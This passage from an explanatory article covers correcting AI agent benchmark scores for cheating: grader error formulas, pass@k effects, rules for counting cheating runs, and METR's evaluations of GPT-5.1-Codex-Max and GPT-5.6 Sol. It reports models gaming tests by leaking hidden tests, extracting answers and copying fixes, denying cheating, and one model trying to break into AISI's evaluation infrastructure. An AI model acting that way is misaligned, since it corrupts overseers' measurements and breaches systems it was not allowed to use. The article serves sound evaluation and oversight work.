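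Repairing a harness also doesn't remove answers that models have memorised. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that SWE-Bench Pro's public fixes are older than the models they tested. A score of 99.4% could therefore reflect both excellent programming and some recall.

Clearer instructions reduce one advantage of memorisation because they state details, such as the function name in the pylint task, that a model would otherwise need to have memorised. A model that has memorised the whole solution still has an advantage on difficult tasks. Dan and colleagues are also publishing repaired tasks with thousands of transcripts, which gives future models more material to learn from.

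## Correcting and reporting the score

Evaluators often have to report a score before anyone has repaired the benchmark, and some models are no longer available to retest afterwards. If evaluators know how often the grader is wrong, they can still estimate the score that a perfect grader would have given.

### Working back to the true rate

Let p be the true rate, meaning the share of attempts in which the agent solves the task by legitimate means. Let s be the chance that the grader accepts such a solution, and f the chance that it accepts any other attempt. Genuine solutions contribute s × p to the observed pass rate q, and the other attempts contribute f × (1 − p), so

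q = sp + f(1 − p).

Collecting the terms with p gives q = f + p(s − f), and therefore

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

Suppose two models each truly solve 50% of the tasks, and the grader accepts every correct solution, so s = 1. The first model gets a false pass on 2% of the tasks it doesn't solve. The second gets one on 40%, perhaps because it searches the environment for answers. Their scores are

first model: 0.50 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.51

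second model: 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.70.

The second model appears to be 19 points better, although the two are equally capable. The correction gives 50% for both. For the second model, the calculation is (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.50.

Transcript audits usually measure the share of passes that are unearned, u, rather than f. In 100 attempts, the second model has 70 passes, of which 20 are false, so u is 29% even though f is 40%. Using 29% as f would wrongly give a true rate of 58%. If s = 1, the correct formula with u is p = q(1 − u), which again gives 50%.

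The corrected rate is only as accurate as the estimate of f. If f for the second model could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.50, its true rate could be from 57% down to 40%. When f is close to s, the grader accepts good and bad work almost equally often, so no calculation can recover the true rate.

### Why each model needs its own error rate

Estimating f once and using it for every model would take less work. But a shared correction never changes the order of two models, and it widens the gap between them whenever the grader makes mistakes, because it divides the difference in scores by s − f, which is then less than one. In the example, using the average f of 0.21 for both models would give estimated true rates of 38% and 62%, so the false gap would grow from 19 points to 24.

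Real models can differ by more than the two in the example. In Scale AI's audit, unearned passes made up 4% to 73% of a model's passes on SWE-Bench Pro, depending on the model. In cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), the highest rate among five models, and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest, 7.8%, according to the news site The Decoder. These figures include failed attempts, so they are not estimates of f. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear trend with capability, so evaluators can't infer a model's cheating rate from how capable it is.

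The value of s can also vary between models. Datacurve's error rates for SWE-Bench Pro give s = 0.76 and f = 0.085, so a score of 60% corresponds to a true rate of 76%. But the 80.3% that OpenAI's audit gives for the best model would correspond to 106%, which is impossible. Either the estimates are wrong or they don't apply to that model, for example because it copied official fixes, which pass even the unfair tests.

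Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to estimate f. AISI found that models did not consistently admit their attempts to cheat, and called these attempts wrong in less than half of cases. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

#### Correcting the auditor

An automated auditor also makes mistakes, and the same formula can correct for them. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents HackDetect, an auditing tool that uses a language model to determine whether the test exposed a shortcut, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result. If an agent opens a hidden file but doesn't use it, HackDetect doesn't count this as inflation.

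HackDetect flagged 331 of 494 passing runs (67.0%) on Frontier Science, a set of scientific problems. In most of these, the agent had found the paper a problem came from and copied its solution. On a sample of runs that people had labelled, the tool caught 29 of the 38 that copied from the paper and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 that worked out the answer. If the auditor is treated as a grader, s is 29/38 and f is 2/12, and the corrected share of unearned passes is

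(0.670 − 0.167) / (0.763 − 0.167) ≈ 0.84.

The models made 960 attempts in all, so their observed pass rate was 51%. Removing the flagged passes lowers it to 17%, and using the corrected share lowers it to about 8%. The 8% figure is very uncertain because 12 genuine solutions are too few to measure the rate of false alarms.

### Repeated attempts multiply false passes

If an agent makes k attempts at a task it can't solve, and each has an independent chance f of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass is

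1 − (1 − f)^k.

With f = 0.05 and ten attempts, the chance of at least one false pass on a task the model can't solve is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Suppose a model always solves half of the tasks and can never solve the others. Its pass@1 is 52.5%, but its pass@10 is about 70%. If the two models in the first example also solved each task either every time or never, their pass@10 scores would be 59% and almost 100%. A correction for pass@k therefore has to use the chance of a false pass over all k attempts instead of f.

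The attempts may not be independent. Suppose 5% of the tasks have a test that accepts any wrong answer, and the other tests accept none. The average f is still 0.05, but the chance of a false pass on a randomly chosen task stays at 5% however many attempts the agent makes. Evaluators can check for this by repeating runs and seeing whether false passes recur on the same tasks.

A stricter score counts a task only if every attempt passes. With f = 0.05, three independent attempts would all be false passes about once in 8,000 sets of three. But this score measures reliability, so an agent that correctly solves a task half the time would pass all three attempts only 12.5% of the time. The score also doesn't help when a test accepts the same mistake every time.

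### Three ways to count a cheating run

When evaluators detect cheating in a successful run, they can count the run as a failure, count it as a success or drop it. Cursor's study of Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro has enough data to compare all three. The study's auditor judged that the model used a retrieved fix in 63% of its successful runs.

| Treatment of passes with a retrieved fix | Score |
|---|---|
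| Count as success | 87.1% |
| Count as failure | 32% |
| Drop | 71% |
| Run the benchmark again in the strict harness | 73.0% |

Counting these passes as failures correctly measures how often the agent did the task as intended. But it underestimates ability, because an agent that copies a fix might have been able to write one. In this case, the model's score in the strict harness was more than twice the score obtained by counting the passes as failures. Counting them as successes overestimates ability, because it assumes that the model could have solved all of those tasks honestly.

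Dropping the runs gave almost the same result as the strict harness here. This won't happen in general, because it requires the dropped tasks to be about as hard as the others, and agents have more reason to cheat on tasks they find difficult. Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy tasks, of which a model can honestly solve 45, and 50 hard ones, of which it can solve 10. Its true rate is 55%. If it cheats successfully on 30 typical hard tasks, it honestly solves 45 easy tasks and 4 of the remaining 20 hard ones. The failure rule gives 49%, the success rule 79% and dropping the runs 70%.

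If the audit is accurate, the failure and success rules give lower and upper limits for the model's honest score. The gap between them shows how much the result depends on the choice of rule. If the audit misses cheating, even the lower limit can be too high.

Reclassifying a few runs can change a score substantially. In its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to check 385 runs. The monitor flagged 27, and people confirmed 14, less than 4% of all the runs, as reward hacking. Counting those 14 as failures, which is METR's normal practice, lowered the model's time horizon by more than a quarter, from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

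The handling of faulty tasks also affects the score. When METR left out seven problematic tasks, the horizon rose to 3 hours 28 minutes. Leaving them out and also counting the reward hacks as successes gave about 5 hours 15 minutes, nearly twice the official figure. METR calls the removal of these tasks "highly biased" because METR looked for problems only in failed runs and so would have missed faults that helped the model succeed.

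### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

The choice of rule had a much larger effect in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's general release. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same type of scaffold.

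METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model should complete half the time. METR reported the result under all three rules.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |
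| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The second figure is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work, and the upper end of the last interval is more than five years. METR did not accept any of the three figures as a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

One reason is that the answer depends heavily on which runs METR identified as cheating and how it counted them. The success rule gives a figure about 24 times as high as the failure rule does, compared with only about 1.4 times for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

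The suite also has too few long tasks. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. Dropping the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the top of the curve was poorly constrained.

A rough calculation shows how sensitive METR's curve is to the scoring of a few long tasks. In METR's formula, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an 80% time horizon of about 30 minutes and a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes, which implies that b was about 0.8. With the same b, a model with a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours would succeed on 43% of 16-hour tasks, and one with a 50% horizon of 270 hours would succeed on 91%. METR usually runs each task six times, so five tasks provide 30 attempts. Scoring about 14 of those attempts differently could make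 the difference between a horizon of a day and a half of work and one of nearly seven weeks. METR fits its curve to all the tasks, so the real calculation is less simple, but the shorter tasks provide little information about where the curve should cross 50%.

The formula also assumes that difficulty increases steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian found that in METR's suite, difficulty for AI models hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. The suite has too few very long tasks to check whether the assumption holds for them.

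The 11.3-hour figure is a poor basis for comparing models, even though it follows METR's standard method. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says the figure would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. But the failure rule penalises a model for every task on which it cheats, even those it could have solved honestly, so a model that cheats more can rank lower without being less capable.

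METR still had to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing models at software and research tasks. It did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research.

### Running the test again without the shortcut

All three rules try to guess what would have happened if the agent had not cheated. Evaluators can find out more directly by closing the shortcut and running the benchmark again. Shao and colleagues define the inflation of a score as

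G = S_exploit − S_intended,

where S_exploit is the score with the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task without it.

In one of their examples, a program has to work out from data which variables cause which. The software that generated the data listed causes before their effects. A method that used this order to rule out possible causes scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without that restriction, so G was 0.621. The submitted code looked normal, and only someone who knew how the data had been generated could have seen the problem.

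In five such comparisons, Shao and colleagues found scores inflated by 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. They did not choose these cases at random, so the range doesn't describe typical benchmarks. The lowest figure, from Frontier Science, may not come from a clean rerun. It exactly equals the difference between runs that closely matched the source paper (0.850) and all the others (0.403), although they describe it as the effect of removing access to the answer. If it was calculated from those two groups, differences between their tasks could explain part of the gap.

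Evaluators should rerun every task, not just the ones where they caught the agent cheating. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each task honestly and cheats whenever its honest attempt fails. If the evaluator reruns only the cheating runs, the agent gets a second honest attempt at exactly the tasks it failed. It solves half of them, and the combined score is 75% instead of 50%. For the same reason, evaluators need to rerun both models to compare them fairly.

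The new runs need an audit too, because an agent that can no longer use one shortcut may look for another. AISI gave a model a cybersecurity task that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model tried to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure by writing code and running it on an outside internet service. The attempt did no damage but set off a security alert.

### What to publish with a score

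Readers can judge a score only if they know how the evaluators produced it. The most useful details are these:

- *Versions*: the exact model, benchmark, grader and scaffold, with the dates of the runs.
- *Resources*: memory, processing power, time limits and the number of tokens allowed.
- *Network access*: which sites the agent could reach, and whether it could see the project's later history.
- *Runs*: how many attempts the agent made at each task, how the evaluators combined them, and what they did with attempts that crashed.
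- *Audit*: which transcripts the evaluators checked, how they checked them, and how often the method misses cheating or accuses honest runs.
- *Unearned passes*: the rate for each model, and the score with those passes counted as failures and as successes.

Shao and colleagues also want reports to state which materials the agent was meant to see and which the evaluators withheld. Without this, a reader can't tell whether opening a file was part of the task or a way around it.

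METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max comes close to this standard. It gives the number of runs the monitor flagged and the number that people confirmed, and states that the monitor caught 95% of known examples of reward hacking by other models. It also gives the limit of 32 million tokens per attempt and notes that the model gained little beyond 5 million. The report also compares scaffolds. The estimated horizon was less than an hour in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, although METR couldn't use exactly the same tasks.

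On November 12, 2025, METR learned that a bug might have affected the version of the model it was testing. According to the report, all its figures date from after that warning, except those labelled as coming from an early version.

The later summary on GPT-5.6 Sol gives the result under each counting rule, which is the most important disclosure in that case. But it does not give the cheating rate or the number of runs METR checked, so readers can't apply their own correction. It does disclose a limit on METR's independence, which is that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text and could have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

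AI companies publish some of this information in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and risks. In the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI warns that its figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ from the figures published at launch. A change in an older model's figure is therefore not necessarily an error, though the warning concerns a set of safety tests, not an agent benchmark. Anthropic went further when it revised Opus 4.6's BrowseComp score, giving the number of unintended solutions and the score before and after the correction.

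A general rate of misbehaviour is less useful for correcting a benchmark. According to Transformer, the GPT-5.6 system card reports that the model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 1 in 400 coding tasks taken from OpenAI employees' work. That rate covers problems such as uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and inventing research results. It can't be substituted for f, which depends on the shortcuts a particular benchmark offers and how its grader responds to them.
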